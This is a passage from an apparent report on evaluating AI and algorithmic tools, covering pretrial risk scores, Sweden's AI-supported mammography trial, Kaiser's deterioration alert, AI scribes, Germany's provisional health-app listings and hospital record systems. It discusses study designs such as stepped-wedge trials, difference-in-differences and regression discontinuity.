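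A better tool could, in principle, affect up to 50 people in 1,000 instead of 5 by changing decisions mainly for those who respond to bail. The Public Safety Assessment predicts who will get into trouble, not who will respond to bail. It gives the same high score to someone whom bail would stop from committing a crime and someone who will commit one whatever the judge decides.

### Comparing the judge with the tool

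*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed decisions from the trial, using the first hearings of 1,891 people from the first year. In each group, 705 people received signature bonds, so the printout made almost no difference overall. But it may have made commissioners more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. The study found no substantial effect on racial differences, and its results suggested that the tool's recommendations were too severe unless a community gave great weight to preventing new crimes.

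Any such judgment has to deal with missing outcomes. If a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody can see what the person would have done on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to compare the two groups anyway. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and commissioners without the printout give signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble, while commissioners with it give them to only 590 such people. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would behave well on a signature bond. The commissioners with the printout must therefore have set bail for about ten more of these people, though nobody can identify which ten.

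The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. This is probably close to the truth. However, lawyers on both sides could also see the printout, and a defense lawyer might have warned a client about a high score.

Using interim data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that commissioners agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but made about as many mistakes as they did without it. The tool alone would have done worse than the commissioners. In the group without printouts, it recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, while commissioners set it for 25 percent, and much of the extra bail would have been unnecessary. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model also gave worse results.

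Other researchers have used the same data to study how to improve the tool and the trial. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looks for new recommendation rules that are very likely to do better than the current ones. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates additional judges in Dane County and shows that judges' responses to an experiment can change its result. For example, a commissioner who sees the printout in half of all cases may learn what it usually recommends and use that knowledge in the other half. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

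A second trial, in four Utah counties, used a different procedure. Judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and each defendant stayed in the same group for every arrest. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from this trial. The Utah judges were harsher than the tool, whereas the Dane County commissioners had been more lenient than it. Without the printout, the Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 46.1 percent when they had it. The same formula can therefore encourage leniency in one county and severity in another, so results from one may not hold elsewhere.

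Arrests in Utah appear to have changed as little as those in Dane County. About 16 percent of people faced a new arrest or citation within two years without the printout and 17 percent with it, based on combining the rates that Imai and colleagues give for each kind of decision. Chance could explain a difference that small. The trial had almost 5,000 cases per group, which is still a small fraction of the 126,000 in the example.

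*Triage Score* mainly proposes a different kind of score, one that compares what would happen under each decision. It separates people who would stay out of trouble either way, people who would reoffend either way, people whom bail would keep from reoffending, and people whom bail would lead to reoffend. A county can then decide how much weight to give to preventing a crime and to avoiding needless jailing. Nobody can observe one person under two decisions, so the score depends on stronger statistical assumptions than a simple prediction does. The paper provides a way to evaluate such scores but does not yet offer one for courts to use.

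### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden tested AI for breast screening in a large trial before adopting it nationally. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University, which led the trial, says these specialists are in short supply. In the trial, called MASAI, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

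Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the first of three planned analyses, a safety check on the initial 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.1, so there was no sign that the software was causing radiologists to miss cancers. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

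Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These are often cancers that the screening missed or that grew quickly afterward. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026), or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

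Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The gain is less impressive than it looks because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more tumors, including harmless ones. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have reached about 78 percent.

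AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra tumors would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. AI may have found them a year or two before that screening would have, or they may never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

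### What made the Swedish trial possible

Sweden already had most of what a good trial needs. Its national program invites women to screening every 18 months to two years, so the researchers could enroll more than 100,000 in under two years without searching for volunteers. In the telehealth trial, by contrast, only about a fifth of the patients the researchers contacted joined. Women in the Swedish trial went to the same appointment whichever group they were in and did not know how their scans would be read, so they had little reason to become anxious or change their behavior. The comparison was clear because having two radiologists read each scan was already standard throughout the program.

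Before the trial, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran the software on old scans from 429 women in southern Sweden who later developed interval cancers. The study could show only whether the software would have flagged those scans, but it gave the researchers a good reason to run a trial and experience in counting interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

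Funding and incentives mattered as much as the records. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centers and the government paid for the trial, so it did not depend on a vendor that could lose sales. A public health system that screens most of the country's women also keeps much of the benefit of what it learns, which weakens the free-rider problem. Even a modest result would be useful to that system because radiologists are scarce, and software that merely did no harm would be worth using for the time it saved. A county court would not get a similar benefit from learning that its risk score makes no difference.

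These advantages are unusual. In early 2026, MASAI was still the only randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. MASAI's findings apply less directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

Even with good institutions, the MASAI trial took almost five years from first enrollment to final results, and the vendor updated its software in the meantime. The trial used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, but both versions flagged about 45 percent of interval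 cancers. A hospital that buys version 2.1 can therefore be fairly confident that it is no less accurate than the version in the trial. But the hospital would have to keep measuring to learn how radiologists' decisions change when the software sends more or fewer scans for a second reading.

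## Staged rollouts that measured as they expanded

The Swedish screening trial took almost five years, longer than most buyers will wait. A staged rollout can be more practical because it lets an organization measure a technology while expanding its use.

### Telling a program from a trend

Suppose the death rate at a group of hospitals would fall from 10 percent of patients to 9, 8 and 7 percent over four periods even without a new program. The program lowers the rate by one more percentage point wherever it is running. Half of the hospitals start it in period three, and the others are still waiting to start when period four ends.

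| Death rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that start in period 3 | 10% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Hospitals still waiting | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

The average death rate fell by 3 percentage points, from 9.5 to 6.5 percent, at the hospitals that started the program, and by 2 points at those still waiting for it. The program's true effect was therefore a reduction of 1 point. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would overstate it as 3 points.

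In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start the program in random order, and none switches back once it has started (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019, *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*). Every site eventually gets the program, so managers may accept this design more readily than a trial that leaves half of the sites without it. But periods with the program tend to come later than periods without it, so the analysis has to allow for the trend over time. In the example, simply comparing all the periods with the program to all the periods without it would give an effect of 2.3 points. Hemming (2018) notes that reports of stepped-wedge trials are often unclear about how the analysis adjusted for time.

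Letting the most eager hospitals go first does little harm if they only have lower death rates, because the method compares changes. But they may also be improving faster. If the early hospitals' death rate was already falling by 1.5 points per period instead of 1, the same calculation would put the program's effect at 2 points, twice its true size. Randomizing the order makes such a difference in trends unlikely when there are many hospitals, but with only four or five it can still happen by chance.

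Other problems can arise even when the order is random. Nurses who learn the program at an early hospital may move to a waiting one and bring their new habits, which makes the program look less useful than it is. The vendor may change its software midway, so that the late hospitals start with a different product and the result averages several versions. And once the last hospital has started, there is no waiting group left for measuring how the effect develops in later years.

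### Kaiser Permanente's alert for deteriorating patients

Kaiser Permanente, an American organization that insures and treats patients, owns 21 hospitals in northern California. Its Advance Alert Monitor uses ward patients' records to estimate, every hour, each patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It issues an alert when the risk reaches 8 percent, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients (Escobar 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). The model has an AUC of 0.82 and, at that threshold, identifies about half of the patients who deteriorate.

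Hospital staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them, so Kaiser does not show the scores to ward staff. Specially trained nurses working remotely check the patient's record and then contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, who may order intensive care or a palliative care consultation. Any benefit comes from the whole service, including the extra nurses, so a hospital that bought only the software should not expect the same result.

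Kaiser first tried the alert in two hospitals, starting in November 2013 at one and April 2014 at the other. *Piloting electronic medical record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* (2016) explains that institutional constraints ruled out assigning individual patients at random. Randomly choosing which hospitals got the alert was also impractical, because the hospitals are far apart and this would have required more resources in a shorter time. The researchers planned a stepped-wedge trial instead. To find comparable patients at hospitals that did not yet have the alert, they wrote software that used stored records to identify who would have triggered one.

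In the end, the order was only partly random. The three hospitals where the researchers expected the most deaths and other outcomes went first, in random order. The other 16 followed in an order based on geography and on how few teams were available to install the system. All 19 started between August 2016 and January 2019.

Escobar compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient triggered a live alert with 28,462 in which a patient would have triggered one if the system had been running. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8 percent of the first group and 20.4 percent of the second had died. Some of this 23 percent reduction reflects the general trend and differences between the patients. Adjusting for these gave a relative risk of death of 0.84, a 16 percent reduction, and the data were consistent with reductions from 10 to 22 percent. The program avoided about three deaths for every 1,000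 patients on the wards it covered.

### How far to trust the Kaiser result

The three hospitals whose start order was randomized supplied almost half of the stays with a live alert, but three hospitals are too few for randomization to balance much. The comparison group also includes patients from the year before the first of the 19 hospitals started, and by the end of November 2018 only one hospital had yet to start. Much of the study therefore compares earlier patients with later ones, and its result depends on how accurately the statistical model estimates the trend over time.

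Kaiser also kept improving its computing, record-keeping and procedures during the rollout. The researchers found no clear change in treatment or monitoring that could explain the fall in deaths, and Escobar could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture was responsible.

If Kaiser's hospitals had been getting safer overall, patients who never triggered an alert should have benefited too, but their death rate fell by only 3 percent, which could easily be chance. This also suggests that the extra attention to alerted patients did not come at the others' expense. This comparison is imperfect, because a general effort to treat the sickest patients better would have helped mainly those who triggered alerts.

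Randomized trials of similar systems give mixed support. Escobar cites a smaller trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts to clinicians shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. A later trial randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to test software that analyzes what nurses enter in the record. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent with the software and 0.95 percent without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Kaiser's program therefore probably saved lives, but the 16 percent figure is less certain than its margin of error implies.

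The results appeared in November 2020, more than four years after the wider rollout began and almost two years after the last hospital had started. The researchers had planned to follow patients for 90 days after an alert but cut this to 30 because people inside Kaiser wanted an answer sooner. The study is still unusual for measuring deaths. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of 46 papers on such tools, found that 37 only built or tested models on past data.

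### AI that writes doctors' notes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Hospitals hope that scribes will reduce this time and the burnout that goes with it.

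Researchers have tested AI scribes in three ways. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at UCLA that randomly assigned 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a stepped-wedge trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to receive a scribe made by Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers, using difference-in-differences to compare the 1,809 who adopted a scribe with those who did not.

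| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got a scribe | Chance decided | Everyone, in random order | Mostly clinicians who opted in |
| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no clear change with DAX | About 22 minutes less per day | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of patient care |
| Burnout | Exhaustion down 0.32 (DAX) and 0.23 (Nabla) on a 0–4 scale | Down 0.44 on a 1–5 scale | Not measured |

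The studies agree that scribes save a modest amount of time on average, partly because doctors often leave them off. At UCLA, doctors used them in only about three visits out of ten. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, the notes for them took about a third less time. At the five centers, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but they may have used it that often because it suited their work.

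At the five centers, clinicians saved 16 minutes on notes, but their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes. They seem to have spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the system, such as checking old records or answering messages.

It is less clear whether scribes reduce work after hours. After-hours work fell by half an hour a day in Wisconsin, but this result depended on a few extreme values. Without the top 3 percent of observations, Afshar and Baumann found a fall of about 11 minutes, no longer statistically significant. Rotenstein and colleagues found a fall of 3 minutes, which could also be chance. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* announced a 30-minute saving in documentation time, but that is the after-hours figure. The figure for notes, 22 minutes, is more reliable.

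### Do scribes reduce burnout?

The best evidence on burnout comes from the Wisconsin trial, where it was a main outcome. The burnout score, which combines exhaustion with feeling disengaged from other people, fell by 0.44 points (margin of error 0.25 to 0.62), according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent. Their sense of professional fulfillment rose slightly, but not enough to meet the trial's standard for significance.

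Even here, the lottery did not produce matching groups. The clinicians who waited longest started with an average burnout score of 2.74, compared with about 2.35 in the other two groups. The analysis allowed for each person's usual level, so this difference matters less than it would in a simple comparison of groups. From week 13 of the 24-week trial, everyone had a scribe, so the researchers could only compare longer use with shorter use. That makes it harder to tell whether the benefit lasted.

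Burnout was a secondary outcome at UCLA, and only the reduction with DAX was statistically significant, even though DAX was the scribe that did not clearly save time. Perhaps doctors find correcting a draft less tiring than writing one, even if it takes as long. But doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own burnout, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

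Earlier studies without a comparison group had also reported large improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent in 30 days. People may sign up for a scribe when they are unusually exhausted and would recover somewhat even without one, just as road deaths in Connecticut would probably have fallen after their record year. The Wisconsin trial makes it more likely that much of the reported improvement was real.

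A hospital still cannot count on the same benefit. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviewed 13 studies of these tools, and its best evidence included only two randomized trials. Results varied so much between studies that the next hospital to adopt a scribe could plausibly see no change in burnout.

### Switching on 2,400 clinicians in one day

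On January 15, 2025, while the Wisconsin trial was still running, Vanderbilt University's health system gave an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at once. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them had used it by the end of March and that it had helped write 20 percent of visit notes. In a survey, 91 percent of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose it. But only 22 percent of the clinicians who received the survey answered it, and keen users were probably more likely to reply.

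Vanderbilt wanted to know whether such a launch was feasible, and it was. Its technical support staff coped, and everyone got access on the same day. But that left the hospital with no waiting group for comparison when measuring time or burnout. If it had randomly assigned clinicians to three waves, six weeks apart, the last wave would have waited 12 weeks, and the study would have had about 36 times as many participants as the Wisconsin trial. Researchers could still compare Vanderbilt with other health systems, but they would have to separate the scribe's effect from other differences between the systems.

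### Why the scribe studies were quick

The five centers began introducing scribes in June 2023, and the first randomized results appeared about two and a half years later, in late 2025. The Wisconsin trial ended in March 2025, and its results were published by December.

Much of the data already existed. Record systems log how long each clinician spends writing notes, so the researchers did not have to watch anybody work. UW Health was already surveying its clinicians with the burnout questionnaire that the trial used. Rotenstein and colleagues could study more than 8,000 people largely because all five centers used Epic's record system, which reports clinicians' time the same way everywhere.

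UW Health also had a standing research program, whose statisticians and trial designers worked alongside the staff installing the software. A hospital without one would have to find researchers, agree on a plan and arrange access to data, and the rollout might be over before it had done so. The Wisconsin team has published its procedures for others to copy.

The same arrangement helped the team find and fix a problem before the trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnostic codes from 79 to 35 percent. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and retrained users. During the trial, Abridge could update its software without warning, so the researchers checked every two weeks for sudden changes in how clinicians worked. They found no sign that the scribe's performance had drifted. About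 800 clinicians at UW Health now use the scribe, and the hospital still monitors it.

Routine data are quick to analyze, but they mostly record what matters to the hospital. None of the three studies measured whether patients became healthier. Physicians at UCLA reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the Wisconsin notes averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy. Neither trial established how often a mistake in a note led to the wrong treatment. There is also little evidence on what patients think. UW Health's researchers invited 856 patients to an interview and spoke to 20, who generally found their clinicians more attentive. Researchers have since registered an analysis of patient experience in the UCLA trial (ISRCTN, *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience*).

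The effect on costs depends on who is paying. UW Health says it has saved $4.4 million by cutting the number of clinicians with human scribes from 250 to 35. At the five centers, each adopter brought in about $167 more a month, before subtracting the price of the AI scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues think some of this may have come from billing for more complex visits, because better notes can justify a higher charge. That would be income for the hospital but an added cost for insurers and patients. The study's estimates are most reliable only for the first five months of use.

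### Germany's apps on probation

A health system can also allow a product everywhere for a limited time, as NICE does in England. Germany has done this with health apps since 2020, on a larger scale and with a legal deadline. The apps help patients manage conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity. Doctors can prescribe them, and public insurers must pay for them.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, describes the scheme's rules. A company applies to the federal drug and device regulator, which has three months to check the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit. The benefit can be better health or an improvement in care that matters to patients. If the evidence is incomplete, a lower-risk app can enter the directory provisionally. The company then has 12 months, or at most 24, to prove the benefit.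 If it doesn't, the regulator should remove the app. Higher-risk apps need proof of benefit from the start.

By the end of 2025, 74 apps had entered the directory, only 14 of them with proof of benefit at the outset. Of the 60 that entered provisionally, 34 later became permanent, 16 left without proving a benefit, and 10 were still on trial. About two-thirds of the 50 with a decision therefore succeeded, though one in five of the successful apps had to accept limits on its original scope.

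*Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* reports an earlier, more favorable count, in which 74 percent of 38 decisions had favored the app by February 2025. Together, the two counts imply that only about half of the dozen decisions since then did so. The numbers are small, but companies with good results have an incentive to submit them early, so later decisions may well include more failures.

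Germany has been faster than NICE, which was still waiting for its first completed set of evidence in May 2025. This is probably because a German company that proves nothing is supposed to lose its place in the directory, and with it the insurers' payments.

The deadline has been harder to enforce than the law suggests. sinCephalea, a migraine-prevention app, entered the directory provisionally in October 2022, and the regulator removed it two years later for lack of proof. The company sued, and the court ordered the regulator to restore the app while the case continued. The app left the directory for good only in January 2026. By then the company was in insolvency proceedings, and insurers may never recover more than €10 million.

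Prices are the insurers' other main complaint. A company can charge what it likes for the first year, and the average is now €544, compared with €227 for negotiated prices. The negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but often retroactively, because negotiations cannot start until the trial period ends. Insurers then have to reclaim the difference, and nine companies have already reported that they cannot pay their debts. First-year payments are not refundable even if the app fails.

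The insurers want to abolish provisional listing, but their own figures better support changing the prices. Apps that later failed cost insurers almost €8 million in their first year, about 2 percent of the €400 million insurers have spent on the scheme. The insurers estimate that they spent €56 million on the gap between first-year prices and the average negotiated price, including for apps that proved their benefit. A lower price during the trial period would save much of this and still give companies a reason to finish their studies, although some small companies might then be unable to afford the studies.

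The companies object that the insurers distort the evidence. Even an application for provisional listing must include a study that points to a benefit, and the companies say this is almost always a randomized trial, according to heise online's *Insurers critique high costs and low benefits of prescription apps*. *Built to Run but Stuck in First Gear* (2026) defends the provisional year as a logical way to give patients quick access while companies gather evidence. But it criticizes the burden of applying twice, for provisional and then permanent listing, which is heaviest for companies with little money.

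Insurers and companies both oppose a 2025 plan under which companies would regularly report, from April 2027, how much patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. Both call it bureaucracy from which nobody would learn anything. They are probably too dismissive. The figures could not show whether an app had made its users healthier, but they could at least show which apps patients abandon after a week.

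## Comparisons made from uneven adoption

Hoping to reduce medical errors and deaths, a children's hospital in Pittsburgh took six days to switch its doctors to ordering drugs and tests through a commercial computer system. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied children transferred there from other hospitals for specialized care. Of these children, 39 of 1,394 (2.8 percent) died in the 13 months before the switch, and 36 of 548 (6.57 percent) died in the five months after it. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

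Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 times. Differences in the children's recorded condition do not explain it either. After adjusting for other influences on survival, Han and colleagues found that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high after the switch (margin of error 1.94 to 5.55). But a before-and-after comparison assumes the death rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Five months cannot cover every season, and a bad winter for lung infections could have raised the rate whatever system the doctors used.

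### Why other hospitals had different results

The adjusted death rate at Stanford's children's hospital fell by 20 percent after a similar change, according to Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues in *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients*. The Stanford study covered about 97,000 admitted patients. Two smaller studies of children in intensive care, one in Seattle, found no increase in deaths.

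Brunette and colleagues studied critically ill patients in a Minneapolis emergency department. In the year before computerized ordering, 10.32 percent died, and in the year after it, 10.31 percent. The margin of error for the change ran from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.5. A 20 percent improvement like Stanford's would have been a fall of about two points, so the department probably did not gain as much, though it may have gained something. The share of patients who went home from the hospital, instead of to a nursing home or rehabilitation center, fell from 66.8 to 64.3 percent. Patients may have recovered less well after the change, but the two years' patients also differed in age, blood pressure and breathing rate, and the study did not adjust for these differences.

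Researchers mostly explain the contrast between hospitals by how each one introduced the software. In Pittsburgh, Han and colleagues found that entering an order took longer than writing one by hand, and a few minutes can matter greatly to a critically ill child. Critics of the study said that five months was too short for doctors to adapt to new routines. The Seattle researchers thought their better result was mainly due to differences in implementation. The other intensive care team credited careful preparation, adjustments for each unit and plenty of technical support.

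In Minneapolis, the computers were beside the patients, most drugs were already in the room, and doctors could still call out orders for drugs needed immediately to save a life. But staff could not enter orders until the patient arrived, which caused a delay of three to five minutes. The servers were slow, and every order produced at least two warnings. Doctors complained that one of them now spent the first critical minutes facing a screen. The death rate still did not change, so irritating software does not always lead to more deaths. The hospital later let staff register patients before they arrived, and doctors could then place about three-quarters of their orders in advance.

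These studies cannot show how much of the difference came from implementation, because each hospital switched only once and the studies covered different groups of patients. Pittsburgh's study covered transferred children who needed urgent treatment, while Stanford's covered every child admitted. Computerized ordering could have harmed the most urgent patients at both hospitals while preventing enough errors among other patients to lower Stanford's overall death rate. Researchers would need data from many hospitals to distinguish between these explanations.

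### What each comparison assumes

Even after every hospital has a technology, old records show who got it and when. Researchers can use those records in several ways, each with its own assumptions:

| Comparison | How researchers estimate what would have happened otherwise | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | They use the outcomes from before the change | Outcomes would have stayed the same |
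| Interrupted time series | They extend the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed it at the same time |
| Difference-in-differences | They assume adopters would have changed as much as non-adopters did | The two groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel |
| Regression discontinuity | They use people just on the other side of a score threshold | People close to the threshold are alike, nobody adjusts scores to cross it, and nothing else changes there |

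Researchers cannot fully check these assumptions. They can only look for warning signs, such as outcomes that were already diverging between two groups before either adopted the technology.

### Do record systems improve with age?

In *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) used data on 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013. The patients were aged 65 and over and had any of 15 common conditions, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation, which funded the research. Hospitals tend to add functions to their record systems gradually, so the researchers counted functions instead of recording only whether each hospital had a system. The average hospital started with 5.7 basic functions and added 0.6 a year, and 13.46% of patients died within 30 days, according to MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with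 reduced hospital mortality rates*.

At the start, each function a hospital had was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. Each of those functions was also associated with a fall of 0.09 points a year after that, and each newly adopted function with a fall of 0.21 points a year. At these rates, the death rate at a hospital with 5.7 functions would have started about 0.6 points above that of a hospital with none, matched it after about 15 months, and been almost two points below it after five years, even if the hospital added no functions.

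At the start, hospitals with more electronic record functions had higher death rates, but this doesn't show that the records caused deaths, since those hospitals may have treated sicker patients. The later improvement is also hard to attribute entirely to software. Taken literally, the figures mean that five years with 5.7 functions reduced the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, or almost a fifth, but well-run hospitals may have been improving their care in other ways while they expanded their record systems. The Rheumatologist notes that the study was not a controlled experiment. Small and nonteaching hospitals gained more, and the researchers suspect that larger and academic hospitals had less to gain because they already had improvement programs.

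Adler-Milstein told UCSF (2018) that electronic records were improving care, but perhaps not as much or as quickly as doctors and policymakers had wanted. The study appeared seven years after the first HITECH payments, so it could not have guided the decision to subsidize the systems.

A hospital that installs a record system should count deaths from the first day, in case they rise as they did in Pittsburgh. But it may have to wait a year or more to learn whether the system helps, so it should decide in advance when to judge the results. Otherwise, supporters can dismiss every disappointing result as premature.

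### An alert with a threshold

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score in Epic's record system that estimates which hospital patients are about to get worse. An academic hospital used it to trigger alerts on four general medicine wards. When a patient's score crossed a set threshold, nurses and doctors followed a shared procedure. Researchers could not learn much about whether this helped by comparing everyone above the threshold with everyone below it, because patients with high scores are sicker.

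Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing patients near the threshold, on either side of it. Suppose an alert goes off at a score of 60. A patient who scores 59 is almost as sick as one who scores 60, but only the second triggers the alert. Researchers can fit one line to the outcomes of patients below 60 and another to those of patients at 60 or above. If the rate of bad outcomes at the threshold is 30 percent on the first line and 20 percent on the second, they estimate that the alert prevents a bad outcome for ten in every 100 patients near the threshold.

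*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method to patients admitted between January 2021 and November 2022. The main outcome was an escalation in care, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. At the threshold, the alert and the response to it reduced the share of patients with an escalation by 10.4 percentage points. Recorded patient characteristics did not jump at the threshold, which supports the assumption that patients on either side of it were similar.

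Comparing patients on either side of the threshold gives better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a general improvement in the hospital would have helped both groups. But the main analysis included only 963 of the 9,938 patients on the wards, and the margin of error ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could be very large or almost nothing.

The choice of outcome also makes the Epic result harder to interpret. An alert brings nurses and doctors together to discuss the patient, and they may then see less need to call the rapid response team. Some of the fall in escalations could therefore reflect staff getting help in a different way rather than healthier patients. Kaiser's study of a similar alert had a weaker design but measured deaths. The Epic result also applies only to patients near the threshold, so it cannot show whether the alert helps patients with much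 higher scores or whether the hospital should lower the threshold.

### What a simulation promised the courts

In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues published a simulation in which an algorithm decided which defendants in New York City to jail before trial. The results suggested that the city could reduce crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24 percent without jailing more people.

The gain comes from jailing some defendants whom judges would release and releasing an equal number whom they would jail. Suppose judges release most defendants, and police later arrest 200 of them again. An algorithm identifies 120 released people who each have a 50 percent chance of a new arrest, and 120 jailed people who would each have a 10 percent chance if released. Jailing the first group prevents 60 arrests, and releasing the second adds 12. Arrests fall by 48, or 24 percent, while the number of people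 in jail stays the same.

Simulations like this assume that the court makes every exchange, although real judges can nearly always ignore the score.

### Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger among people rated as low or moderate risk, as the tool's supporters would have hoped.

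But more than half of the increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, a researcher at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also noticed judges overriding the tool.

An evaluation that ended after six months would have shown success and missed the decline. This bias is the opposite of the one in hospitals, where early results can make a useful record system look harmful. Over time, nurses and doctors gain practice with software they have to use every day, but judges may stop paying attention to a score they are free to ignore. An evaluator cannot assume that early results are always too pessimistic.

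### A tool that arrived with other reforms

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, began using the Public Safety Assessment in June 2014. The research organization MDRC evaluated the change with funding from Arnold Ventures, which developed the tool. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) used an interrupted time series. It extended the monthly trend of January 2012 to May 2014 past the change and compared the prediction with what happened, focusing on people arrested in December 2014, six months after the change.

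Only 40.4 percent of these defendants faced cash bail, compared with the 51.1 percent expected from the earlier trend. The risk score may not explain the whole drop, because the county had also trained its staff and encouraged a general move away from cash bail, and its leadership changed soon afterward. An interrupted time series measures the combined effect of all these changes as a shift beginning in June 2014.

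The county's procedures allowed the researchers to separate some of them. A magistrate makes the first decision soon after an arrest, before staff have calculated the score. Only people still in custody after that hearing go before a judge, who sees the score. In domestic violence cases, state law generally reserves the decision for a judge, so magistrates could not affect which of those cases reached the judges.

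| People arrested in December 2014 | Did the decision-maker have the score? | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
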